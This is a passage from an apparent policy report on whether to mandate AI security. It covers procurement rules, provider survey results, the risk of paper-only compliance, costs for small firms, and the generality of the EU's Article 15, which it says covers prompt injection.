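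A procurement rule could reach companies that Article 15 does not. If a council required suppliers to follow the code for any chatbot that handles residents' data, a supplier would probably build the controls into the product it sells to everyone. The rule would have little effect on a business that sells nothing to the public sector. It would also work only if the council checked for the controls, since a supplier can tick a box on a tender form, as on any other questionnaire, without having them in place.

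In the same survey, 51% of AI security providers said legislation would encourage them to offer more services, and 71% said higher client demand would. Among software security providers, however, 55% chose legislation and 33% chose client demand. One possible reason is that AI security is a newer market in which providers are still looking for customers.

These answers are weak evidence that legislation would improve security. Providers would earn more if a law forced companies to buy their services, whether or not the services worked. Providers were also asked what they would sell, rather than what their customers would put into practice. But legislation could well increase demand. More than half of the providers that saw strong interest from customers gave regulatory requirements as a reason, and just under half mentioned contracts.

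### The case against mandates

Critics of mandatory rules worry that companies will produce paperwork in place of security. Lai and colleagues' readiness survey offers some support for this. Six of the 15 respondents said their projects handled compliance mainly through documents such as checklists, tables and wikis, and none had automated the collection of evidence. A checklist can still be useful if someone has to test the system to complete it, but it does little good if an employee copies last year's answers after the supplier has replaced the model.

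The risk that companies comply only on paper depends on what the rule requires. A company can write an AI risk policy in an afternoon and never follow it. It is harder to fake a test in which an outsider logs in with the AI system's account and tries to open forbidden records. But independent checks cost more, which may be one reason why Cyber Essentials Plus is much rarer than the basic certificate.

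Small companies have the strongest case against mandates, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever the size of the business. Lai and colleagues cite interviews with 23 organisations about AI standards, which found that high costs, short timelines and overlapping rules were particular obstacles for start-ups and smaller companies. Those companies also had less say in the committees that write the standards. If a threat model and security tests take ten days, they use about 4% of one employee's working year. A company with 6,000 employees could spread that cost over many more sales than one with 60.

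The EU has tried to reduce this burden. The 2026 amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and a simpler quality management system. The EU also weakened a duty on every organisation using AI. Previously, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. This saves effort for a business that uses AI to draft advertisements, but it also removes some pressure to train the person who connects an AI assistant to a customer database.

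Giving suppliers more of the duties would also reduce the burden on small companies, but the 60-person firm would still have to restrict its assistant's access to the firm's own database.

Supporters of mandates can point to DSIT's interviews, which found that organisations in heavily regulated sectors such as healthcare tended to check their suppliers more formally. One healthcare charity got updated information from its suppliers every year. Many smaller organisations outside these sectors avoided the subject altogether. The comparison does not prove that regulation caused the difference, because healthcare organisations also hold sensitive records and might be more careful even without the rules.

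Detailed rules can also become outdated, which is one reason DSIT kept the UK code general. The EU also kept Article 15 general. Its wording about inputs that make a model err covers many prompt injection attacks without naming them, and it leaves the technical detail to standards, which are easier to revise than legislation. But late standards can delay the law, as they did in 2026.
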